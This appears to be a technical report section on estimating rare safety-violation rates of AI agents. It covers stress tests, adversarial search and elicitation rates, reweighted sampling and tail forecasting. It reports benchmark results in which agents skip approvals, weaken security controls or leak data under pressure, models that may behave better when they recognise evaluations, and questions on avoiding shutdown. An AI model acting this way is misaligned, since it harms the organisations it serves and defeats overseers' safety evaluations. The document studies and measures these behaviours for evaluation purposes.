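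Suppose the old version has completed 755 clean episodes, enough to meet the 0.1% target with c = 90%. How many episodes the new version needs depends heavily on φ.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean episodes by the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 206 |
| 80% | 1,929 |

An assessor can simply add the two records together only if they are certain that the update did no harm. If φ is no higher than 1 − c (10% here), the old evidence provides no guarantee about the new version.

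With φ at 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many episodes as the old one did, despite the old version's favourable record. The old version needed only 755 because the assessor was already 90% confident in it before testing. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with direct grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, such as an unchanged and verified filter, could test it with 755 episodes without relying on the old version's record.

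A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. With φ at 99%, the new version needs no testing if the old one has between 1,011 and about 154,000 clean episodes. Beyond that, the number of clean episodes the new version needs rises again. Such a long clean record suggests that the old version is nearly perfect, and under the worst prior, a nearly perfect old version is paired with a new version that just misses the target. With φ at 80%, the new version needs at least about 1,750 clean episodes, however long the old record is.

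A history of improvement doesn't justify a high φ, because the latest update, like a repair, may have made things worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that regression tests, simulation before release and limits on what further training may change could support φ. All of these are easier to apply to a changed filter than to a retrained model.

Salako and Muhammad discuss the related choice of how to count runs after a repair. Littlewood advised restarting the count, but a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and David Wright found a more cautious option, which is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, the test that required 4,602 clean runs then requires 9,229 runs in total. Since the failure happened within the first 4,602 runs, at least 4,627 remain, slightly more than a restart would require. Neither rule protects against a repair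 near the end of the test that makes the program worse, but both require thousands of clean runs after the repair.

### Whether the prior decides the result

Critics of Bayesian methods object that choosing a prior amounts to assuming the conclusion. The example with c = 90% supports this objection. The assessor begins with 90% confidence that the agent is 100 times better than the target requires, and the test raises confidence that the agent meets the target only from 90% to 95%. An assessor who began with 95% confidence would not need the test at all. A developer who wants to release an agent has an obvious motive to choose a high c.

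One reply is that what a pass means depends on the prior even when the test leaves it out. Suppose 90 of every 100 agents submitted for testing have a violation rate of 1%, and the other ten never violate. About 4.5 of the bad agents will complete 299 clean episodes, along with all ten good ones, so 31% of the agents that pass will be bad. If the proportions were reversed, only 0.5% of the agents that pass would be bad. The ordinary test passes at most 5% of bad agents in both cases, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular agent is safe also needs to know what kinds of agents developers submit.

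Conservative Bayesian inference also states the disputed assumption openly, as a single number, c, that readers can replace. A developer can publish the clean record with the number of episodes required at several values of c, and a regulator who finds 90% too generous can use the row for 50% or 10%. But the chosen value of c may still be wrong. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for very high reliability the partial prior strongly influences the result, and that more research is needed to find situations in which someone can justify it. For an agent whose only evidence of safety is its training, the ordinary requirement of 2,995 clean episodes is easier to defend than 755.

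## Making violations more frequent: stress tests, search and reweighted sampling

Without strong earlier evidence, an evaluator needs about 30,000 episodes with no violations to show that an agent violates a constraint in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. Engineers often talk of accelerating such a test, which can mean running the same episodes faster, making the conditions harder so that violations become more frequent, or choosing risky tasks more often than users would and then correcting the result for the difference. Running episodes faster saves time but doesn't reduce the number needed. The other two methods can reduce it if the evaluator knows something about how the agent fails.

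### Running episodes faster than real time

Butler and Finelli also calculated expected test times for systems that receive inputs at different rates, using a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and a tenth of a second of testing per input.

| Inputs in operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
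| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

All of the gain comes from running tests faster than real time. Testing one input takes a tenth of a second, so a system that receives one input a month can be tested on a month of operation in that time. A system that receives ten inputs a second gains nothing, because its inputs already arrive that fast. If slower systems also take proportionally longer to process each input, as Butler and Finelli expect, the testing time in every row of the table goes back to 1.14 million years.

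An office agent spends some of its time waiting, and a simulator can skip that time. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses a virtual clock in which a wait command moves the time forward by up to four hours at once. With such a clock, an evaluator can finish 30,000 episodes sooner, but still has to run all of them.

### Harder conditions and the acceleration factor

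The acceleration factor is the violation rate under harder test conditions divided by the rate in ordinary use. The evaluator divides the bound on the rate under harder conditions by this factor to get a bound on the ordinary rate.

If an agent completes 300 stressed episodes without a violation, its violation rate under stress is below 1% with 95% confidence. If stress makes violations 100 times more frequent, the agent's ordinary rate is below 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 clean episodes to show without stress. If stress makes them only 10 times more frequent, the same result shows that the ordinary rate is below 0.1%. The evaluator needs separate evidence of how much stress raises the rate, because the stressed episodes alone can't establish it.

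To measure the factor, the evaluator needs violations from ordinary use, which it lacks. Suppose an earlier version of the agent had ten violations in 1,000 stressed episodes and ten in 100,000 ordinary ones. The estimated factor is 100, but the evaluator can be 97.5% confident only that it is at least 37. Allowing a 2.5% error for the factor and another 2.5% for the stressed rate, 300 clean stressed episodes by the new version show an ordinary rate below 0.033%, rather than the 0.01% that a factor of exactly 100 would give. This also assumes that the update left the factor unchanged. Measuring the factor took 101,000 episodes, over three times as many as an ordinary test of the new version, so it is worthwhile only if the records already exist or the evaluator can reuse the factor for many versions.

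Applying a single factor also assumes that violations have the same causes in both conditions. Suppose that tight deadlines make an agent skip approvals 100 times as often, but don't affect how often it misreads a file name and deletes the wrong file. If it skips approvals in 0.001% of ordinary episodes and deletes the wrong file in 0.1%, its ordinary violation rate is 0.101% and its stressed rate is 0.2%. The agent has a 55% chance of completing 300 stressed episodes without a violation. An evaluator who then applied the factor of 100 would report an ordinary rate below 0.01%, when the true rate is about ten times that.

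If cause i produces violations at an ordinary rate rᵢ and the stress multiplies that rate by Aᵢ, the test bounds the sum of the Aᵢrᵢ. The evaluator wants a bound on the sum of the rᵢ, and the only safe way to get one is to divide the test's bound by the smallest Aᵢ. Some causes may become rarer under stress. An agent that has time to spare might delete files it considers clutter but never do so under a deadline, and then no number of stressed episodes without a violation would limit the risk.

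Two agents can be compared without knowing the factor, as long as it is roughly the same for both. Suppose agent A violates in 0.1% of ordinary episodes and agent B in 0.05%. If the stress test multiplies both rates by 10, showing the difference takes about 3,700 episodes per agent instead of 37,000. But if it multiplies A's rate by 10 and B's by 40, the stressed rates are 1% and 2%. About 1,800 episodes per agent then give an 80% chance of a significant result in favour of A, the agent that violates twice as often in ordinary use.

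### Whether one stress affects different agents equally

*Unfinished-Bench* can be used to check whether different agents have similar factors, because Lee and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a source of pressure. They built 97 scenarios in seven fictional organisations, each with staff, internal documents and chat messages. Every task conflicts with a rule and nobody is available to give approval, so an agent that keeps the rule has to stop short of the goal and report back. In one scenario, for example, the agent has to release a research payment that needs two signatures and has only one. The user states the rule in one version of each scenario, and in another it appears only in an internal document that the task points to. Software scores each run by checking whether the protected item, such as the payment, has changed.

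Lee and colleagues put pressure on the agent by instructing it to continue until the task is complete. If it stops early, an automatic message sends it back to work, up to six times. They tested 12 open models on two variants of each scenario, which gives 194 pairs of runs per model for each position of the rule.

| Model | Where the rule appears | Violation rate without persistence | With persistence | Factor |
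|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Document | 64.9% | 89.7% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Document | 5.7% | 14.4% | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | User's instructions | 12.9% | 15.5% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | User's instructions | 12.4% | 11.9% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | User's instructions | 1.5% | 12.4% | 8.0 |

For document rules, the gap between gpt-oss-120b's factor of 1.4 and DeepSeek's 2.5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because gpt-oss-120b's violation rate started at 64.9% and couldn't rise by a factor of more than 1.54. DeepSeek's rate had plenty of room to rise. The odds of a violation have no such ceiling, and persistence multiplied them by 4.7 for gpt-oss-120b and by 2.8 for DeepSeek.

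The user-stated rules give a better test because all the rates are low. Without persistence, Gemma 4 31B had three violations in 194 runs and gpt-oss-20b had 24. With persistence, Gemma had 24 and gpt-oss-20b had 23. An evaluator who ran only the stressed test would have found almost no difference between two models whose unstressed rates differ by a factor of eight. Part of the reason may be that gpt-oss-20b used none of the work tools in 22% of its unstressed runs with user-stated rules. Such runs contain no violations, however likely the model is to break a rule when it does use the tools.

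Moving the rule from the user's instructions to a document is a much stronger stress, and its effect varies even more. Without persistence, the move raised gpt-oss-120b's violation rate by a factor of 5, from 12.9% to 64.9%, and Gemma 4 31B's by a factor of 43, from 1.5% to 66.0%. Again, the two models had similar violation rates in the harder test despite very different rates in the easier one.

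The factor also varies with the type of rule. Averaged over the 12 models, persistence raised violations of document rules from 28.6% to 50.9% where the agent could use an emergency procedure to bypass a restriction, but only from 42.9% to 46.1% where the rule protected data from leaking. DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened a security control in none of 26 runs without persistence and in six of 26 with it, but leaked data in one of 28 runs under both conditions. The stressed runs exposed a weakness that the ordinary runs had missed, so stressed tests are worth running even when nobody can convert their results into a violation rate for ordinary conditions.

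Persistence is a poor way to save effort. For user-stated rules, it raised the average violation rate from 4.7% to 8.5%, a factor of 1.8. Over all tasks with a rule, the median number of calls to the model rose from 18 to 40 per run, a factor of 2.2. If the factor of 1.8 held for rarer violations, the evaluator would need about 45% fewer episodes but more calls in total. Lee and colleagues regard persistence as a normal condition for agents that work unattended and didn't design it to save effort. The rates with persistence are the ones to report for such agents.

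### What a failed search is worth

An evaluator can also search for a violation, adapting each attempt to how the agent responded to earlier ones. The search finds a violation with probability q₁ if the agent is unacceptable and q₀ if it is acceptable. Kaur calls these probabilities elicitation rates. As with clean episodes, each independent search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the agent is unacceptable by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

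In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so one failed search reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. If an unacceptable model causes harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide as much evidence.

If both rates are 90%, a failed search provides no evidence, even though the search usually succeeds against bad agents. With rates of 90% and 85%, five failed searches reduce the odds by a factor of 7.6, which is a smaller reduction than the single search above achieved. Evaluators who report only how often their attacks succeed are giving something like q₁, but readers also need q₀ to interpret a failed search.

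This is a particular problem for claims about rare violations. An agent that breaks a rule once in 20,000 ordinary episodes may be acceptable, and one that breaks it once in 1,000 may not be, but a skilled searcher might get both to break it. Then q₀ is nearly as high as q₁, and a failed search doesn't distinguish the two agents. A failed search is better evidence about whether the agent has a particular weakness at all, because the searcher should rarely succeed against an agent without it.

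Searching for violations also changes what counts as one test. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has run one search, not a hundred tests. A second independent result requires a new search with a different operator or random seed and no access to the first attempt. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a test the most likely way to misuse this calculation in the evaluator's favour.

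Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to be capable of the violation. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. A few controls give only a rough estimate of q₁. If the search finds the violation in nine of ten, q₁ could plausibly be as low as 61%. With q₀ at 10%, a failed search would then reduce the odds by a factor of only 2.3 (1.2 bits), instead of the factor of nine implied by a q₁ of 90%. The measured q₁ may also be too high for the agent under test, for example if that agent recognises evaluations and behaves better in them than the control did.

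### Searching an agent's possible runs

A successful search shows that a violation is possible but usually not how likely it is. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining search with a calculation of likelihood. It describes BOA, a program that explores the different runs an agent could produce from the same prompt. Language models choose each word or word fragment at random from a probability distribution, so a program with access to the model can calculate how likely any given run is.

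BOA builds a tree of possible continuations, a few word fragments at a time. It explores widely at first, then goes deeper where a judge model considers a violation likely. When a branch reaches a tool call, BOA carries it out in the test environment and continues from the result. It drops branches that are too unlikely, with a cut-off that falls as the run gets longer. The user sets this cut-off through a number ε, which says how unlikely a run may be relative to a typical run of the same length. The safety score is

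(total probability of the safe runs above the cut-off) / (total probability of all runs above the cut-off).

The score leaves out every run whose probability is below the cut-off ε, so it isn't one minus the violation rate. Suppose an agent refuses a request in exactly the same words 20% of the time, and the other 80% of its behaviour is spread evenly over 100,000 different runs, a tenth of which are violations. With ε at 0.001, only the refusal is likely enough to count. The agent gets a perfect score of 1, although its violation rate is 8%.

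Reporting the total probability above the cut-off would fix this. If the explored runs made up 99.9% of the probability and none was a violation, the violation rate for that prompt would be at most 0.1%, with no sampling error. Covering that much of the probability is realistic only for short outputs. If an agent writes 500 word fragments and the most likely choice at each point has a probability of 90%, the most likely run has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

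Lin and colleagues tested BOA on four open models and 72 prompts, with up to ten minutes per prompt. They compared it with a single run per prompt in which the model always picks the most likely next token. On prompts where all four models were safe in that single run, Llama-3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88 under BOA, so BOA found violations that the single run missed.

Repeated ordinary runs might have found them too, but the experiments don't include this comparison. If a prompt had a violation rate of 12%, 20 random runs would include at least one violation 92% of the time, and for most of the models BOA generated about as much text as 10 to 20 runs. The paper describes BOA's score as the share of explored runs that the judge considers safe. If the program didn't weight these runs by their probability, the score would make violations look more common than they are, because the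 search looks for violations. BOA seems most useful for finding examples of violations, and its scores are hard to convert into a violation rate.

### Sampling risky cases and correcting for it

Importance sampling gives an estimate of the ordinary violation rate from a test that deliberately includes more risky cases. Let P(x) be the probability of episode x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Let h(x) be 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 if not. The ordinary violation rate is

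r = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The second sum is the average of [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) over episodes drawn from the test distribution. The evaluator can therefore draw n episodes from Q, give each violation the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and estimate the rate as

r̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ).

On average, this estimate equals r as long as the test can produce every violation that could occur in ordinary use. Formally, Q(x) has to be above zero wherever P(x)h(x) is. This is the support condition. The variance of the estimate is

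(1/n) × [Σ P(x)² h(x)/Q(x) − r²],

compared with (r − r²)/n for ordinary sampling. It is small if Q makes violations much more likely than P does. The ideal Q would produce only violations, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. Each would then have a weight of exactly r and the variance would be zero, but constructing this Q requires knowing r already.

Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve shared folders, and the agent deletes something without permission in 10% of those tasks and never elsewhere, so its violation rate is 0.1%. An evaluator draws half of the test episodes from shared-folder tasks and half from the ordinary mixture, so 50.5% of them involve shared folders. Each violation then has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. In 1,000 episodes, the evaluator would see about 50 violations and estimate a rate of about 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points.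 Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 episodes for the same precision.

### Learning where the failures are

In that example, the evaluator knew in advance which tasks were risky. With the cross-entropy method, the evaluator tries to learn this from the agent's failures. They sample some inputs, keep those on which the agent fails, shift the test distribution towards inputs like them and repeat. Weights correct for the shift in every round.

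In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to school mathematics problems rather than safety tests. They turned nine problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, giving around 100,000 versions of each, and tested three models. They took the answer a model gave most often in several attempts as its answer, which removes many accidental errors and leaves the systematic ones. The remaining errors were highly concentrated. For example, on a problem about juggling balls, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

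For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer inputs than ordinary sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. No other combination of model and template gained more than about 17-fold, and several gained almost nothing. Gemini's gain on the same template was about 1.1-fold when its answer was the most common of four attempts instead of 16, because the failures were less concentrated. Kim and colleagues report gains for the best settings they found, so an evaluator who has to choose the settings in advance would probably gain less.

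They left out nine of the 27 combinations because the models made no errors in 100,000 inputs. These combinations are the most like a safety test that has found no violations. The cross-entropy method updates its sampling distribution using the failures it observes, so if a round produces none, the distribution stays the same. Because the method starts from ordinary sampling, it would continue with ordinary sampling until the first failure appeared. Importance sampling can therefore measure a rare kind of failure precisely once somebody has found it, but the cross-entropy method doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed to find the first failure.

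Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoid waiting for the first failure by changing the model instead of the inputs. For each model they study, they make an altered version that is more likely to give harmful responses. They sample responses from the altered version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This estimates how often the original would respond harmfully to a particular request. They keep the altered version fairly close to the original to prevent the weights from becoming extreme.

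On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 such responses mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. The comparison covers only requests for which the ordinary responses included at least one harmful one, so it provides little evidence that the method is accurate for probabilities far below one in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of five in a trillion, its lowest estimate, but a reworded version of that request had an estimated probability of 0.15%. An evaluator who wants a rate for ordinary use therefore has to sample many wordings as well as many responses.

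In the same work, which of two models ranked as safer depended on the number of responses per request. When each model always chose its most likely words, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With a few randomly sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 responses per request the order had reversed. After 10,000, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

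This reversal doesn't show which model is more harmful per response. A model that always responds harmfully to 1% of requests and never to the rest has ten times the harm rate of a model with a 0.1% chance of responding harmfully to any request. Yet after 10,000 responses per request, the first will have failed on 1% of requests and the second on almost all of them. Counting requests with at least one harmful response is useful for judging what a persistent attacker could obtain, but comparing violation rates requires the weighted estimates, averaged over requests.

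Applying this to agents is harder. Angell and colleagues tested single responses from models without extended reasoning. They give a formula for conversations with several turns but haven't tested it. Their method also needs access to the model's internals. Over a longer episode, the weight is a product of one ratio per step, and its variation grows quickly. If the steps were independent and the average squared ratio at each step were 1.2, the average squared weight after 50 steps would be 1.2^50, or about 9,100. A few episodes with huge weights would then dominate the estimate.

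### Causes that the risky sample leaves out

If the agent in the shared-folder example also violates its constraints in 0.1% of all other tasks, for a reason nobody has thought of, its true violation rate is 0.199%. If the evaluator tests only shared-folder tasks, the support condition fails. The estimate then settles on 0.1%, and running more episodes only makes the evaluator more certain of that wrong figure.

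When half of the test episodes come from the ordinary mixture, the support condition holds, but a short test can still miss the second cause. In 1,000 episodes, about 495 involve other tasks, and there is a 61% chance that none of these contains a violation. The evaluator will then report about 0.1%, with a margin of error of less than 0.03 percentage points. If one such violation appears, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate by 0.2 points. The estimate is right on average because it is usually too low and occasionally much too high. The usual error bar does not reflect this, because it is computed from the violations that the evaluator saw.

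Designing a test around one agent's failures can also bias comparisons between agents. Suppose agents A and B each violate their constraints in about 0.1% of ordinary episodes, but B does so only in shared-folder tasks and A only in other tasks. If the evaluator designed the test around B's failures, A will have no violations in 61% of tests of 1,000 episodes, and will look safer. Kim and colleagues found that different models fail on different inputs. A fair comparison therefore needs a test distribution that covers both agents' known failures, and it must allow for unknown ones.

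Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, provide an upper bound that includes such an allowance. They draw a share α of the test cases from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. Every ordinary case then has at least 1 − α times its usual probability of appearing in the test, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If r̂ is the weighted estimate and V the observed variance of the weighted results, the true failure rate is below

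r̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α))

with a confidence of 1 − β. The middle term covers ordinary sampling error. The last depends only on the number of cases and the largest possible weight, and it allows for failures that haven't appeared yet.

This allowance makes the bound considerably looser. The table applies the bound, with α at one half and 95% confidence, to the agent whose only violations involve shared folders and whose true violation rate is 0.1%. It compares the result with the Clopper-Pearson bound from ordinary episodes, assuming that each test produces the expected number of violations.

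| Test episodes | Bound from ordinary sampling | Bound from reweighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.170% | 0.284% |
| 100,000 | 0.118% | 0.121% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105% | 0.103% |

Reweighting improves the bound only beyond about 150,000 episodes, even though it makes the estimate 53 times more efficient. The inequality behind the bound is somewhat loose, but bounding the rates for shared-folder tasks and other tasks separately, with 5,000 episodes each, still gives a combined bound of about 0.18%, no better than ordinary sampling. With 10,000 episodes, most of the uncertainty comes from violations that might occur in other tasks, and running more shared-folder tasks can't reduce that uncertainty.

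When the test finds no violations, reweighting increases the number of episodes needed. Showing a rate below 1% with the certified bound takes about 1,720 clean episodes when α is one half, compared with 299 ordinary ones. A simpler argument reduces this to 598. The violation rate in the test is at least half the ordinary rate, so it is enough to show that the test rate is below 0.5%. Either way, the evaluator has used half of the test on a region where the agent committed no violations.

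Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems, using a statistical model to learn where the failures were. In the first, a car following another car, failures made up 0.845% of cases and lay in a narrow strip at the edge of the supposedly safe conditions. The reweighted bound approached the true rate much faster than the ordinary one. In the second, a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, the learned region missed some failures, so the researchers drew only 15% of the cases from it. After a million simulations, the reweighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary one 1.43%, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The gain was small, but the guarantee holds even if the learned region is wrong.

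The reweighted estimate depends on the ordinary distribution being right. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, the assurance company where one of the researchers works, lists this among the assumptions behind the bound, along with a simulator that represents the real system well enough. In the example, if shared folders come up in 2% of users' tasks instead of the assumed 1%, every violation should have nearly twice the weight, and the agent's true violation rate is 0.2%, twice what the test reports.

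## Extrapolating from near-violations and from parts of an episode

When a test produces no violations, even under stress, an evaluator can still extrapolate from tasks where the agent nearly committed one, from separate tests of the steps that lead to one, or from how fast the violation rate fell while developers fixed the agent. OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour will be by simulating real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that these estimates lose resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

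### A line through the riskiest queries

A model that refuses a request may have had a 1% chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance, and a single run can't show which. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this chance for every query in a test set and uses the highest values to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set of queries. The calculation has four steps.

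1. Measure p, the probability that the model's response to a query shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Unlike p, which can't exceed 1, the score has no upper limit.
2. Rank the scores. The i-th highest of m scores estimates the level that a share S = i/(m + 1) of all queries exceeds.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
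4. Extend the line to the score ψₙ that only one query in n exceeds.

For the last step, setting S = 1/n gives −ln n = aψₙ + b, and therefore

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is then pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). The published formula has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which must be a mistake.

Suppose the line passes through p = 0.0001% for the one-in-100 query and 0.01% for the one-in-1,000 query. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.5, which gives the following forecasts.

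| Share of queries that are at least as risky | Score | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

With the published sign, the one-in-1,000 query would have a probability of 99% instead of 0.01%, so the line wouldn't match the data it was fitted to. Forecasts with this error could hardly be as accurate as Jones and colleagues report, so the sign error probably didn't affect their experiments.

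The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. For many distributions, the share of values above a given level falls roughly exponentially once the level is high enough, so its logarithm falls in a roughly straight line. For other distributions the line bends, and ten scores are often too few to tell the difference.

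If the line in the example held over the whole range of queries, the average of p over all queries would be about 1.3 in a million. An ordinary test would need about 2.3 million clean episodes to show a violation rate that low. But about 92% of this average comes from queries riskier than the one-in-1,000 query, and a test of 1,000 queries would contain hardly any of these. The average also depends heavily on the slope. In the table, each tenfold step cuts the exponent of p by a third, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²·⁷. If each step beyond the one-in-1,000 query halved the exponent instead, the average would be 5.7 in a million, more than four times as high.

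### How accurate the forecasts are

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to obtain instructions. They measured the probability that each of four models would give one specific harmful answer. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

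The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average it missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to about 1.3 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average.

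The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the bell curve in 72%. Both rates are far above the 5% allowed for a 95% upper confidence bound, so these forecasts can't replace one. Multiplying every forecast by ten wouldn't fix this unless most of the large misses were overestimates. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still needed.

For violation rates, the most relevant forecast is the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour when each query gets one response. With 1,000 test queries, this forecast was off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

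Jones and colleagues also tested choices closer to those an agent makes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about topics such as avoiding shutdown, under system prompts that gave it different jobs. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecast, when no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, as is the case after a clean test. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended tasks.

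One experiment tested whether such forecasts could predict which of two models, one cheap and one expensive, would find the more effective attack when writing queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. An evaluator who compares the extrapolated tails of two agents should therefore trust only very large differences.

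The method takes little compute when the behaviour is one specific sentence, because a program with access to the model can calculate p in a single pass. An agent can break a rule in many ways, so the evaluator has to estimate p from repeated runs. Jones and colleagues did this for harmful instructions in general, with at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. For an agent, 1,000 scenarios with 100 runs each make 100,000 episodes, and a scenario with a violation probability of 0.01% would still have a 99% chance of showing no violations in its 100 runs. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. Angell and colleagues used their weighted estimates to forecast the risk of queries outside their test set, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes its own sampling method as a way to produce estimates for such forecasts.

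*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) uses the beta-binomial model to extrapolate from a few attempts per problem to many. Its predictions improve when more of the attempts go to harder problems. The method helps an evaluator predict what a persistent user could obtain from known queries, but it doesn't reveal riskier queries that the test left out.

### When the test set lacks the riskiest kind of task

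Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their deployment sets were at most 1,000 times larger than their test sets. A forecast can fail badly even when the distribution is the same. Suppose one scenario in 5,000 is of a kind that leads to a violation half the time. A test of 1,000 scenarios has an 82% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 episodes of real use would contain about 20. These scenarios alone would produce a violation rate of 0.01%, about 75 times the rate in the earlier example, and the ten highest scores from a test that contained none of them would not reflect that risk.

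*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports such failures with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, using prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They also explain why the method more often forecasts too high when the tail is straight. The top score in a small test set is on average rarer than its rank suggests, so relying on its rank makes the forecast climb too quickly. This bias is present with ten scores and a deployment set 100 times the size of the test set, as in the main example of Jones and colleagues, and it fits their finding that most forecasts were too high. It isn't a dependable safety margin, because a bend in the tail or a kind of task missing from the test set can outweigh it.

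Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Because a model could also become predictable by becoming riskier, their main method blocks adjustments meant to raise a task's risk score.

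In one experiment, a language model had instructions never to reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, whereas a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training on the same prompts reduced it by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training also made the model far less likely to leak the password.

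In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and a few layouts had many traps. The score was the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible result, so the method doesn't depend on language-model probabilities. Training for predictability cut the forecast error by a factor of 14, which was no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent only to perform well. After both sets of forecasts were corrected, the factors were 52 for predictability training and 26 for performance training.

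On the toxic prompts, earlier training runs had ruined the model's replies, but a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Training might also lower a model's measured risk without making it safer, for example if the model leaks the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't count it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained version in none.

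The training needs large task sets that include the rare, risky kind of task, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only on kinds of task that the training had covered. A developer could use the training to learn more about known dangers from later small tests, but it doesn't protect against kinds of task that nobody has thought of.

### Testing each step separately

Some violations require several steps in order. Suppose an agent must not send customer data outside the company, which it could do only by exporting the data to a file and then uploading the file. The violation rate is p₁ × p₂, where p₁ is the probability that it exports the data and p₂ is the probability that it uploads the file once the file exists. The evaluator can test the second step directly by starting the agent in an environment that already contains the file.

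If the agent completes 150 tests of each step without taking it, the probability of this record is

(1 − p₁)^150 × (1 − p₂)^150.

The 95% bound is the largest value of p₁ × p₂ for which this probability is at least 5%. The product is largest when both steps have a probability of 0.99%, which gives a bound of 0.0099%. Showing the same bound with whole episodes would take about 30,000 of them. With three steps and 100 clean tests of each, the bound falls to about one in a million, still from 300 tests in total. An equal split gives the lowest bound here. With 250 tests of one step and 50 of the other, the bound for two steps would be 0.018%.

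The saving in tests depends on every step being rare. If the agent exports the data in half of all episodes, perhaps because many tasks legitimately call for it, p₂ has to be below 0.02% to keep the violation rate below 0.01%. Showing this takes about 15,000 clean tests of the second step. If the agent exports the data in every episode, it takes 30,000 again.

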